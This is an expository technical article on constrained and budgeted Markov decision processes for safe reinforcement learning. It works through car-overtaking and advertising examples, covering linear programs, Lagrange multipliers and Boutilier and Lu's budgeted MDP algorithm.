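# Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Cost Constraints: Budgeted Markov Decision Processes from Finite Models to Deep Learning

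## Rewards, costs and budgets: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Safe reinforcement learning under cost constraints adds a second number, the cost, which measures whatever the designer wants to keep low, such as near misses, energy use or money. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost below a threshold. Most algorithms of this kind train the agent for a single threshold, chosen in advance. In budgeted reinforcement learning, the threshold is an input to the trained agent, so an operator can tighten or loosen it without retraining.

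### A car behind a truck

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. In a simple example, a car on a road with one lane in each direction is always in one of two states: "blocked", behind a slow truck, or "clear", with open road ahead. A blocked car can follow the truck or try to overtake it through the oncoming lane. A car on a clear road just drives on. Each action brings a reward, here a rough measure of progress, and has transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each possible next state.

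| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is "blocked" | Chance that the next state is "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Follow | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Blocked | Overtake | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Clear | Drive on | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption, built into the table, that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on the car's earlier history. A realistic model would include the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles in the state, partly to make that assumption hold.

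A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might be to always overtake when blocked, or to decide by tossing a coin. To compare policies, we need to reduce a long stream of rewards to a single number. The standard way is to use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward t steps in the future by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, the time scale over which future rewards still matter, which is ten steps in this example. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite, since rewards between 0 and 1 have a discounted sum of at most 1/(1 − γ).

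The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted total reward for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same expected total when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. The Q-function is more useful for choosing actions, because an agent that has the Q-function of the best policy only needs to take the action with the largest Q-value in its current state.

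### The Bellman equation, with numbers

The best Q-function, written Q*, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q* appears on both sides, so the equation does not give Q* directly. But inserting any guess for Q into the right-hand side produces a new guess. This update is the Bellman optimality operator, T, and applying it repeatedly is called value iteration.

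For the car, start from a guess of zero everywhere. One update returns the immediate rewards: 0.2 for following, 0 for overtaking and 1 for driving on. At this point following looks better than overtaking, because the guess takes in only one step. A second update gives:

- Follow: 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.452
- Overtake: 0 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.756
- Drive on: 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.828

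Overtaking is now ahead because the update includes the value of the open road that probably follows it. With further updates, the three values settle at about 7.42, 7.91 and 9.01.

They settle because T is a contraction. The distance between two Q-functions is their largest gap over all states and actions. When T is applied to both, the rewards cancel because they are the same in each, leaving γ times the difference between two averages of maxima. Neither averaging nor taking a maximum can widen the largest gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the two Q-functions end up at most γ times as far apart as before. T therefore has only one fixed point, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. In the example, the largest change was 1 in the first update and 0.828 in the second, below the 0.9 that the contraction allows.

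The contraction property also gives a rate of convergence. Chen and colleagues show that the error after k updates is at most γ^k times the initial error, however many states there are. For the car, 69 updates are enough to bring every estimate within 0.01 of the true value. The property matters here because the budgeted version of the operator, covered in a later section, lacks it.

### Learning from a batch of transitions

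The calculation above used the transition probabilities in the table. Researchers call this case known dynamics, and they call solving it planning. More often, a designer has only samples, which are records of what happened when a car in some state took some action. The agent may gather samples by acting, or it may have to learn only from a stored dataset, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

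Continuous states create a separate difficulty. A table can store Q for two states, but a car's speed and its distance to the next vehicle are real numbers, so the table would need infinitely many rows, and any dataset covers only a small fraction of them. The agent therefore has to estimate Q in states it has never encountered, using data from similar states.

Fitted-Q handles both problems at once. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, set it out for a batch of four-part records (state, action, reward, next state). In the first round, an ordinary regression method learns to predict the reward from the state and action. That prediction is the first estimate of Q. In each later round the inputs stay the same, and the algorithm recomputes only the target for each record, as

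target = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where Q is the estimate from the round before. Then it runs the regression again on the new targets.

This formula contains no transition probabilities. In the second round of the car example, a record of a successful overtaking attempt has the target 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and a record of a failed attempt has the target 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If four attempts in five succeed, the average target is 0.756, the same value that the Bellman update gave. Least-squares regression estimates the average output for each input, so with enough records it can approximate this value without using the probabilities.

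Any regression method can fill this role. Ernst and colleagues used ensembles of decision trees. Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, used a neural network, which can represent nonlinear functions and tends to give similar values to related states. But a network's weights affect its output everywhere, so a correction for one state can make its estimates for others less accurate. Riedmiller considered this the main reason that networks learn slowly and unreliably when updated after every step. Retraining on the whole batch in each round fits the network to the earlier data as well. Riedmiller tested a network with two hidden layers of five neurons on a simulated pole-balancing task. With about 300 recorded transitions, 23 of 50 training attempts produced a network that kept the pole up in every test, and with about 1,200, all 50 did.

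With regression, convergence is no longer guaranteed in general, because the contraction argument assumes exact updates and each regression step adds error. Ernst and colleagues proved convergence for methods that predict with a fixed weighted average of the targets, such as nearest neighbours, but the proof does not cover their more accurate tree method or neural networks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists among the common pitfalls the belief that convergence in tables carries over to networks.

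### Adding a cost and a budget

Nothing so far distinguishes a careful car from a reckless one. Suppose that every attempt to overtake has a cost of 1, because it puts the car in the path of oncoming traffic, and that the other actions cost nothing. The cost signal R_c is separate from the reward R_r, and the budget β is the largest total cost allowed. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, state the objective for a starting state s as:

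maximise over π: E[Σ_t γ^t R_r(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s]

subject to: E[Σ_t γ^t R_c(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s] ≤ β

Here E is the expected value, the average over all the ways events might unfold. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most β. An MDP with a cost signal and one budget chosen in advance is called a constrained MDP (CMDP).

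For a car that starts blocked, always following the truck earns 4.57 at a cost of 0, and always overtaking earns 7.91 at a cost of 2.09, where the cost is a discounted count of overtaking attempts. A budget of 3 therefore doesn't restrict the policy, while a budget of 0 forbids overtaking. With a budget of 1, the best policy overtakes at random only some of the time and earns 6.17.

This constraint applies in expectation, so individual runs can exceed the limit. A policy that incurs no cost in 99 runs and a cost of 100 in the hundredth has an average cost of 1, so it satisfies the constraint with β = 1. The formula also doesn't cover the learning period. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many CMDP algorithms meet the limit only once they have converged and may break it before then. The paper adds the requirement that every policy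 tried during training meet the limit, though still on average.

### Why a limit and not a weight

A designer could avoid the constraint by choosing a weight w and maximising reward minus w times cost. (Lagrangian methods, covered in the next section, adjust such a weight automatically.) In the car example, the best policy with w = 1.5 overtakes at every opportunity, for a cost of 2.09, while the best policy with w = 1.7 never overtakes. At w = 1.6, these two policies and every mixture of them score the same, so no weight singles out the policy with a cost of 1. Carrara and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a car company that weighs speed against crashes. Each choice of weights defines a line of equally good combinations of the two, and the company can't control where on that line its policy ends up.

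Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that a similar failure occurs in a problem with one unknown, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit less than 1. Every weight on sin x below 1 gives a solution that breaks the limit. Every weight above 1 drives sin x to 0, which worsens the objective needlessly. They also argue that a weight has no meaning on its own. It sets an exchange rate between quantities in different units, and the designer learns its effect only by training a model with it. A limit is in the units of the cost itself, so anyone can check whether the trained system meets it. Loosening a limit is also easier to notice than lowering a weight, which can look like routine tuning.

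Finding weights that work can take a lot of trial and error. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated game character to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced an agent that met it, and many of these agents also did well at the main task. When they added the lava requirement, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did well at the main task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid or a better search might have found some, but the results suggest that good weights become harder to find as requirements are added.

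Limits must also be chosen carefully, because one that is sensible for one task can be too strict for another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tested a cost limit of 20 on every task in a suite of simulated robot problems, and on two of them returns fell to near zero for every method. Roy and colleagues partly solve this problem with costs that record only whether an event happens. The limit is then a frequency, such as 1% of the time, which a designer can choose without experiments. Ramirez and colleagues apply their argument only to non-negotiable requirements, and accept that a weight may work better for a mild preference.

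### Why the limit may have to change

Even a well-chosen limit suits only particular conditions. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that moves between an empty highway and a crowded urban area. Stricter limits usually mean more cautious behaviour and less reward, so a limit strict enough for the city wastes time on the highway, and loosening it to suit the highway makes it too loose for the city. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a paper on safe following distances, describes the same problem with physical safety margins, where braking ability and road friction vary so much that values chosen at design time are either unsafe or overly cautious.

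In the truck example, cutting the budget from 1 to 0.5 for a busier road lowers the best achievable reward from 6.17 to 5.37. An operator might accept that loss, but a policy trained for a budget of 1 does not take the budget as an input, so it would keep overtaking at the old rate.

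## Constrained Markov decision processes with one fixed budget, 1985 to 1999

The theory for a small model with a budget chosen in advance was largely complete by the end of the 1990s. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, worked out the form of the best policy. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) reduces the search for that policy to a linear program, which computers solve routinely. A linear program is an optimisation problem in which the objective and the quantities being limited are all weighted sums of the unknowns.

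Beutler and Ross had computer and communication networks in mind, where a designer might want to limit how often the system crashes. These systems handle so many jobs in a short time that discounting hardly matters, so they maximise the average reward per step while limiting the average cost per step. The linear program below is the discounted version, which matches the objective in the previous section.

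### A linear program over discounted counts

The program doesn't search over policies directly. Its unknowns are numbers x(s, a), one for each state and action, which count how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted:

x(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

These counts are convenient because the expected discounted reward is a weighted sum of them, and so is the expected discounted cost. Cevher (2025), in a lecture on the method, multiplies them by 1 − γ, which makes them add up to 1. The result is a probability distribution called the occupancy measure. Without that factor they add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the total cost is on the same scale as β. The program is then:

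maximise: Σ_s,a x(s, a) R_r(s, a)

subject to, for every state s: Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_s′,a′ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

and: Σ_s,a x(s, a) R_c(s, a) ≤ β

and: x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The objective is the expected discounted reward. The next line is a set of flow equations, one per state. The left side counts the visits to s, and the right side adds the probability μ(s) of starting there to the arrivals from each state s′ after each action a′. The arrivals are multiplied by γ because they come one step later. The transition probabilities P appear only in these equations, as coefficients. Without the equations, the best solution would put the car on the clear road all the time, whether or not it ever got past a truck. The third line keeps the expected cost within the budget, and the last one rules out negative counts.

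For the car that starts behind a truck, with γ = 0.9 and a budget of 1, the three unknowns are f for following, o for overtaking and d for driving on.

- Maximise 0.2f + d
- Blocked: f + o = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9f + 0.2o + 0.1d)
- Clear: d = 0.9 × (0.1f + 0.8o + 0.9d)
- Budget: o ≤ 1

The solution is f = 3.54, o = 1 and d = 5.46, with a reward of 6.17. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives the policy. The car is blocked 4.54 times, in discounted terms, and overtakes 1 of those times, so the policy is to overtake with a probability of 22% whenever the car is blocked.

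This policy ignores the past, but remembering how often it had already overtaken would not improve it. Szepesvári (2020) explains why in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The counts of any policy, including one that uses the whole history, satisfy the flow equations. Dividing them as above gives a memoryless policy with the same counts, and therefore the same expected reward and cost.

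The linear program also limits how much randomness the agent needs. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more nonzero unknowns than equations and active limits, here at most the number of states plus one. Each state the agent visits needs at least one nonzero unknown. This leaves at most one extra, so the policy needs to randomise in at most one state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends this result to infinitely many states and to M constraints, where the best policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness.

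### Why the model must be finite and known

The program has one unknown for each state-action pair and one flow equation for each state. It is trivial for the car with two states, but a more realistic model might record four continuous quantities: the car's speed, its position in the lane, the distance to the next vehicle and that vehicle's speed. A grid of 100 points on each gives 100⁴ = 100 million states. With three actions, the program has 300 million unknowns and 100 million flow equations. A fifth quantity, such as the distance to an oncoming car, would multiply both numbers by 100.

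The grid approach is sound. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, 2018) proves that the best value in the finite model converges to that of the original model as the approximation improves. However, a finer grid makes the program larger, and each added dimension multiplies its size.

The program also needs a value for every P(s | s′, a′), because these probabilities appear in the flow equations. An engineer who has only recordings of traffic must first estimate them or use a method that learns them along the way. Such methods existed for small models. *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains* (1991) shows that a controller that does not know the transition probabilities can still reach the same optimal cost as one that does. However, the result applies only to finitely many states and actions, and its criteria concern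 only the long run, so it guarantees nothing about what happens while the controller is still learning.

### A price on each unit of cost

Beutler and Ross took a different route, called Lagrangian relaxation. They removed the limit and replaced the reward at each step with

reward − λ × cost

This is the weighted objective from the previous section, with the weight now written λ and called the Lagrange multiplier. The objective subtracts λ for each unit of cost. For any fixed λ, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve. Beutler and Ross proved that raising λ never increases the reward or the cost of the resulting policy, so one can search for the smallest λ that brings the cost within the budget.

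Each price also gives an upper bound on what any policy can earn within the budget. Define

D(λ) = max over π of: expected reward − λ × (expected cost − β)

For a policy that keeps to the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so subtracting λ times the bracket never lowers the score. D(λ) is therefore at least as large as the best reward within the budget. In the car example with β = 1, λ = 1 gives a bound of 6.82 and λ = 2 gives 6.57. The lowest bound is 6.17, at λ = 1.6, which equals the reward from the linear program. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the true optimum. Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the gap is zero under suitable conditions.

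The optimal Lagrange multiplier also measures how much reward each unit of budget adds. Here it is 1.6, so halving the car's budget of 1 lowers the reward by 0.8, which accounts for the loss on the busier road in the previous section.

The Lagrange multiplier gives the right value but, as the car example showed, may not identify the right policy. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2018) show this with a single decision in *A Fitted-Q Algorithm for Budgeted MDPs*. A risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, a safe action has neither, and the budget is 1/2. An agent that takes the risky action with probability p has an expected reward of 10p and an expected cost of p. The budget therefore limits p to 1/2, and the best policy is to flip a fair coin, for an expected reward of 5. The only deterministic policy within the budget always takes the safe action and gets no reward.

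With a penalty, the risky action scores 10 − λ and the safe action scores 0. A solver therefore chooses the risky action every time if λ is below 10, which incurs twice the permitted cost, and the safe action every time if λ is above 10. When λ is exactly 10, the two actions and all mixtures of them tie, and an ordinary solver will typically return one of the two pure actions.

Beutler and Ross proved that the solution always has this form, at least for the average reward per step. Either some deterministic policy is optimal, or the optimum mixes two deterministic policies by tossing a biased coin at every step. As λ rises, the cost may jump from above the budget to below it. At the value of λ where it jumps, a policy that exceeds the budget and a policy that stays under it tie for the best penalised score, and mixing them keeps that score. The average cost changes smoothly with the bias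 of the coin, so some bias makes the cost equal the budget. No other policy within the budget can have a higher average reward, because its penalised score and its cost are both no higher than the mixture's. In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross reported a stronger version, in which the two policies differ in only one state.

The right probability of overtaking depends on when the car tosses the coin. The car could toss one coin before setting out and then either always overtake or always follow. To spend a budget of 1 on average, it should then choose overtaking with a probability of 48%. If it tosses a coin every time it is blocked, the right probability is 22%, as before, and the expected reward is again 6.17. Overtaking with a probability of 48% at every truck would raise the expected cost to 1.56.

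The theorem requires that at least one state be reachable from every state under every deterministic policy, and that some deterministic policy have a cost strictly below the limit. When the limit equals the lowest achievable cost, a suitable finite Lagrange multiplier may not exist, and Beutler and Ross left that case partly open.

Random policies can be hard to justify in practice. Szepesvári gives two examples: a website that chooses at random what a customer sees, and an autonomous car, where it would be difficult to explain a random action or hold anyone accountable for it. But forbidding randomness can reduce the reward, which falls from 5 to 0 in the risky-or-safe example. It can also make the computation much harder. With one limit, we can easily check whether any policy meets it by minimising the cost and comparing the result with the limit. With two limits, the same check is NP-hard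 for memoryless policies without randomness, so a fast general method for it would also lead to fast methods for many other notoriously difficult problems.

The proof, which Szepesvári takes from Eugene Feinberg, starts from the problem of finding a route through a network that visits each of N points exactly once and returns to the start. The points are the states, the links are the actions, and leaving the starting point earns 1. A policy that returns every m steps earns 1/(1 − γ^m). An upper and a lower limit can fix this value at 1/(1 − γ^N), so that a policy satisfies both only if it visits every point exactly once before returning to the start.

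An agent with memory has another way to avoid randomizing. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* shows that, for long-run averages and a single constraint, a fixed rotation between actions is also optimal. If the agent faced the risky-or-safe choice repeatedly, it could alternate between the two options.

### Whether a single reward could replace the constraint

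These results bear on a long-running argument about Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one reward signal. If the hypothesis is right, a designer could replace a limit on cost with a well-chosen reward and get the same behaviour.

Szepesvári argues that merging reward and cost into a single reward, even with the best multiplier λ, gives an MDP whose solution need not solve the original constrained problem. He calls the belief that it does the scalarization fallacy. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one may have none. The constrained optimum does maximise the merged reward, but so do many policies that break the limit or leave some of the budget unused. Similarly, every rock-paper-scissors strategy wins equally often on average against an opponent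 who chooses at random, but only random play is safe once the opponent can adapt.

A better-designed reward would not help in the risky-or-safe example either. Whatever rewards a designer assigns to the two actions, the coin flip's expected reward is their average, which can't be higher than both. A single reward can therefore make the coin flip one of several optimal policies, but not the only one.

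Defenders of the hypothesis could reply, among other things, that a limit on average cost is a poor description of what the designer wants, because standard expected-utility theory doesn't allow anyone to strictly prefer a coin flip to both of its outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, takes a related approach. It sets out to specify which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it.

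Another response to Szepesvári's negative result is to change the model. The result concerns MDPs with the same states and actions as the original problem, and a different model may be able to incorporate the constraint. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, shows that when the cost of a run must stay within its limit with probability one, the problem becomes a standard MDP.

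Szepesvári also defends a weaker reading of the hypothesis, as advice to understand single-reward problems before moving on to harder ones. Algorithms for single-reward problems are still useful under constraints if they improve the policy gradually while a second process keeps adjusting λ, as many deep-learning methods do. This is a good argument about research priorities, but it doesn't support the stronger reading, because an agent with an adjustable λ is no longer maximising one fixed reward. The counterexample still holds for a limit on average cost in an unchanged model.

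### When an optimal plan stops being optimal

Bellman's principle of optimality holds for ordinary MDPs but can fail with a fixed budget. When it holds, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state the agent later reaches, so a solver can find the best action in each state without tracking how the agent got there.

If the car starts on a clear road instead of behind a truck, again with a budget of 1, it can overtake at every opportunity. Trucks turn up later, so discounting reduces their cost, and the expected total is only 0.99. But once the car is blocked, the expected cost from then on is 2.09. A car that started out blocked with a budget of 1 should overtake only 22% of the time. The best action when blocked therefore depends on where the trip began. Boutilier and Lu (2016) note in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*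 that a constraint of this kind generally makes sense only with a specified starting state or distribution over starting states.

Haviv (1996) presented a more troubling case in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, and Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) give its numbers in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. It first moves with equal probability to one of two places. One is a group of states that it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. The other is a state y, where it has two actions. Action a leads to a permanent income of $10 per step, and action b leads to $20 per step with 10% of the time in bad states.

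An agent that started at y would choose b, since 10% is within the limit. But for an agent at the original starting point, planning to choose b at y gives an expected frequency of 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, which exceeds the limit. That agent has to plan on a and forgo half of the income because of what would have happened on the branch it didn't take.

Chong and colleagues show that a version of Bellman's principle holds if the limit changes along the way. The unlucky branch uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points (0.5 × 20%). That leaves 2.5 points for a branch with probability 0.5, so the limit at y is 5%, and a is the best action there under that limit. The same correction works for the car, where a budget of 1 on the clear road is equivalent to a budget of 2.11 on arrival behind the first truck, which is enough to overtake every time.

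The correction restores the mathematics but doesn't fully answer Haviv's objection. An agent that has reached y knows it has escaped the unlucky branch, so it seems odd for that branch to keep restricting its choices. Chong and colleagues accept that this concern is legitimate, and add that the corrected limit can also become unreasonably loose in states the agent rarely reaches. How much this matters depends on the application. Boutilier and Lu consider limits on the average suitable when a policy runs many times and the runs can share a budget. In advertising, for example, savings on one customer can offset overspending on another. But the caution of other cars doesn't offset the risk to a passenger in one car. Haviv removed the problem by applying the limit to each run separately.

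The other solution is to keep the average limit and make the remaining budget part of the state. "Blocked with 2.11 left" and "blocked with 1 left" are then different states, each with its own best action. But the agent needs a policy for every possible remaining budget, and a linear program for one fixed β doesn't provide that.

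## Budgeted Markov decision processes: solving for every budget at once, 2016

The budgeted MDP (BMDP) came out of online advertising. A single ad rarely produces a sale, but it can make a customer curious, and later ads can build on that curiosity. An MDP can represent this process, with the customer's level of interest as the state. *Budget Optimization for Online Campaigns with Positive Carryover Effects* (Archak and Muthukrishnan, 2012) modelled search advertising as a constrained MDP and solved it with a linear program or a simpler greedy algorithm. On data from several advertisers, both methods raised expected revenue by 5% to 10% over the best plan that ignored the lasting effects of ads.

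This model takes the budget for each customer as given. Boutilier and Lu noted that it therefore does not help an advertiser decide how much to spend on a customer, or when to move money from one customer to another. In *Budget Allocation for Sequential Customer Engagement*, a talk about the work, Boutilier described one aim as finding the "sweet spot" in spending. Finding it requires the whole curve of value against budget, but a constrained MDP gives only one point on that curve.

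A single MDP covering all the customers would be too large to solve, because 1,000 customers with 15 possible states each have 15^1000 joint states. But the customers affect one another only by drawing on the same budget, so Boutilier and Lu could solve the problem for one customer for every possible budget, then divide the money among customers.

Boutilier had already co-written a paper on a similar decomposition, *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues, 1998), which planned simulated air campaigns with a limited stock of weapons and many targets. The method computed the value of each target for every number of weapons remaining, then assigned weapons one at a time to the target where the next weapon added most. It repeated the whole assignment after every step. Exact dynamic programming took up to six hours for six targets and 60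 weapons, while the approximate method handled thousands of targets in under 15 minutes. In that problem, the number of weapons used could never exceed the stock, whereas Boutilier and Lu limited expected spending.

### A separate budget for each next state

A BMDP has the same parts as a constrained MDP, except that nobody fixes the budget in advance. Its solution is a value function V(s, β), the highest expected reward from state s with a budget of β, and a policy that takes both s and β as inputs. Boutilier and Lu assume that every state has at least one free action, so that some policy fits even a budget of 0. With t steps to go, their recursion is:

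V_t(s, β) = max over a and all β_s′ of: R_r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_t−1(s′, β_s′)

subject to: R_c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) β_s′ ≤ β

The agent chooses an action and, at the same time, a budget β_s′ for every state that might come next. The immediate cost plus the discounted average of the next budgets must not exceed the current budget. (In their tests, Boutilier and Lu left γ out of the second line, so that a dollar spent later counted in full.)

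Only the discounted average of the next states' budgets has to fit within the current budget, so one next state can receive more than the entire current budget. For example, when the car is on the clear road with a budget of 1, it has only a 10% chance of being blocked at the next step. The plan can therefore assign a budget of 2.09 if the road is blocked, enough to overtake at every opportunity, and 0.99 if it stays clear. The constraint holds because 0.9 × (0.1 × 2.09 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.99, which is below the budget of 1.

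The recursion therefore includes the changing limit that Chong and colleagues used to make Bellman's principle hold again. It is also open to Haviv's objection that branches the agent never reached can restrict its choices.

### Spending where the next unit adds most

If the policy cannot randomise, the value rises in steps as the budget grows, jumping each time the budget becomes large enough for a better plan. Boutilier and Lu call the budgets at which it jumps "useful" and show that each state has finitely many of them when the number of remaining steps is finite. Their algorithm finds them by going through the combinations of useful budgets across the next states.

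This search can be very slow. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, studied a reversed form of the recursion, in which the agent commits to a reward target for each next state and minimises the cost. A single update can be as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. McMahan's algorithm rounds the targets instead of searching exactly, and gets as close to the optimum as the user wants in polynomial time.

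Randomising makes the problem easier. An agent that can spend either 2 or 4 can also spend 3 on average by tossing a coin. Allocating the budget is then like filling a bag with items that can be divided, where it is best to start with the item that has the most value per unit of weight. Boutilier and Lu prove that the same greedy rule is optimal here, and they call the ratio "bang-per-buck".

For example, suppose that an ad costs 1 and that a customer who sees it becomes either interested or indifferent, with equal probability. There is no discounting, and the ad brings in nothing immediately. An interested customer is worth 2 with no further budget, 10 with a further budget of 2, and 14 with a further budget of 6. An indifferent customer is worth 0 with no further budget and 8 with a further budget of 4.

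For an interested customer, the first 2 units of budget add 8, or 4 per unit, and the next 4 units add only 1 per unit. For an indifferent customer, the 4 units add 2 per unit. The advertiser therefore allocates the budget in this order:

| Addition to the plan | Value added per unit | Expected spending | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the ad and spend nothing more | – | 1 | 1 |
| Spend 2 if the customer is interested | 4 | 2 | 5 |
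| Spend 4 if the customer is indifferent | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Spend 4 more if the customer is interested | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Each addition applies only half the time, so it adds half its amount to the expected spending and half its benefit to the expected value. The ratio of benefit to spending stays the same, so the algorithm can sort the additions without considering the probabilities.

The algorithm makes a list like this for every action and then merges the lists. Suppose a customer who sees no ad always becomes indifferent. Then not advertising now earns 0 with a budget of 0 and 8 with a budget of 4. The algorithm discards the second point because the plan with the ad earns 9 for the same budget. It also discards showing the ad and then stopping, which earns 1 for a budget of 1, because a fair coin toss between doing nothing and the plan that costs 2 has the same expected cost and earns 2.5 on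 average.

The four remaining points have values of 0, 5, 9 and 11 for budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 6. On a graph, the lines joining them form the upper edge of the convex hull, like a string stretched over all the points from above. These lines are the customer's value function one step earlier, which the algorithm can use in the next update.

A program that runs the finished policy must store the budget assigned to each possible next state and pass the right one on. With a budget of 4, the advertiser shows the ad and has 3 left. The plan then assigns a budget of 2 to an interested customer and 4 to an indifferent one, since an extra unit adds less value for the interested customer. Total spending is 3 or 5, and 4 on average. If the program instead subtracted the price of the ad and continued with 3 in either case, the expected value would fall from 9 to 8.5.

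### The shape of the value curve

Boutilier and Lu prove that the value never falls as the budget grows, because every plan that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. They also prove that the value is concave, meaning that each extra unit of budget adds at most as much value as the one before. This holds because the agent can choose randomly between the best plans for two budgets. Changing the probabilities achieves every point on the straight line between the values at those budgets, so the best value can't lie below that line.

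For the car that starts behind a truck, the curve rises in a straight line from 4.57 at a budget of 0 to 7.91 at a budget of 2.09, then stays flat. The slope of the line is 1.6, the Lagrange multiplier from the previous section. In a larger model, each segment has its own slope, which is the rate at which extra budget raises the return at that level.

With a finite number of steps, the curve also consists of finitely many straight segments. When no steps remain, the value does not depend on the budget, so the curve is flat. Each earlier step combines finitely many segments from the next states and discards some, so the number stays finite. With an infinite horizon, the curve is still concave and never falls, but it may have infinitely many segments. A finite calculation can approximate it. If the remaining error in the Bellman equation is at most ε, the computed values are within ε/(1 − γ)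 of the infinite-horizon values.

The number of useful budgets is finite but can be enormous. Boutilier and Lu's upper bound is the product of the number of actions and the largest number of next states, raised to the power of the number of steps. With five actions, two next states for each and 50 steps, the bound is 10^50. Boutilier and Lu therefore prune the curve as they build it, removing a point when the segments on either side have nearly the same slope or when a segment is very short. Removing a point lowers the curve by no more than the difference in slope times the length of the segment, so they can track the error.

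### Tests on advertising models

The smaller test model had 15 states, representing a customer's progress through a product search, and five actions, representing levels of advertising. More intense advertising cost more but made the customer more likely to move toward a purchase and less likely to give up. Boutilier and Lu solved the model for 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.975, first exactly and then with three pruning schedules. The hybrid schedule used mild pruning for 45 updates and exact computation for the last five.

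| Method | Average segments per state | Time in seconds | Largest error in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3,066 | 1,055 | – |
| Mild pruning | 18 | 18 | 4.84 |
| Aggressive pruning | 10 | 10 | 4.84 |
| Hybrid | 481 | 29 | 0.21 |

The error of 4.84 is serious because the true value there was only 26.61. The hybrid's largest error was 0.21, where the true value was 58.77, so it hardly matters. The hybrid was still about 37 times as fast as the exact method.

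Boutilier and Lu attribute the hybrid's accuracy to contraction, since exact updates at the end shrink the errors from earlier pruning. However, a discount factor of 0.975 guarantees a reduction of only 12% over five updates. The rest of the improvement probably depended on the details of this model. In a second model, with 1,469 states, the hybrid reduced the error less. Its largest error was 3.9, compared with 5.13 for mild pruning throughout. Both errors were small relative to true values of around 170.

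Boutilier and Lu built that second model and a much larger one from a big advertiser's records, which contained 3.6 million sequences of contacts with customers. In the larger model, each state was a history of up to ten recent events, giving 451,582 states. They solved it only with aggressive pruning. The curves averaged about 12 segments per state, and each update took 1,168 seconds, so 50 updates took about 16 hours. The size of the errors is unknown because there was no exact solution for comparison.

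The larger model was also a weak test of budgeting. The records covered customers' behavior only under the advertiser's existing policy, so Boutilier and Lu had to guess the effects of other actions. Boutilier called the resulting models "unsatisfying" because the actions had little influence on customers and the best policies were mostly to do nothing.

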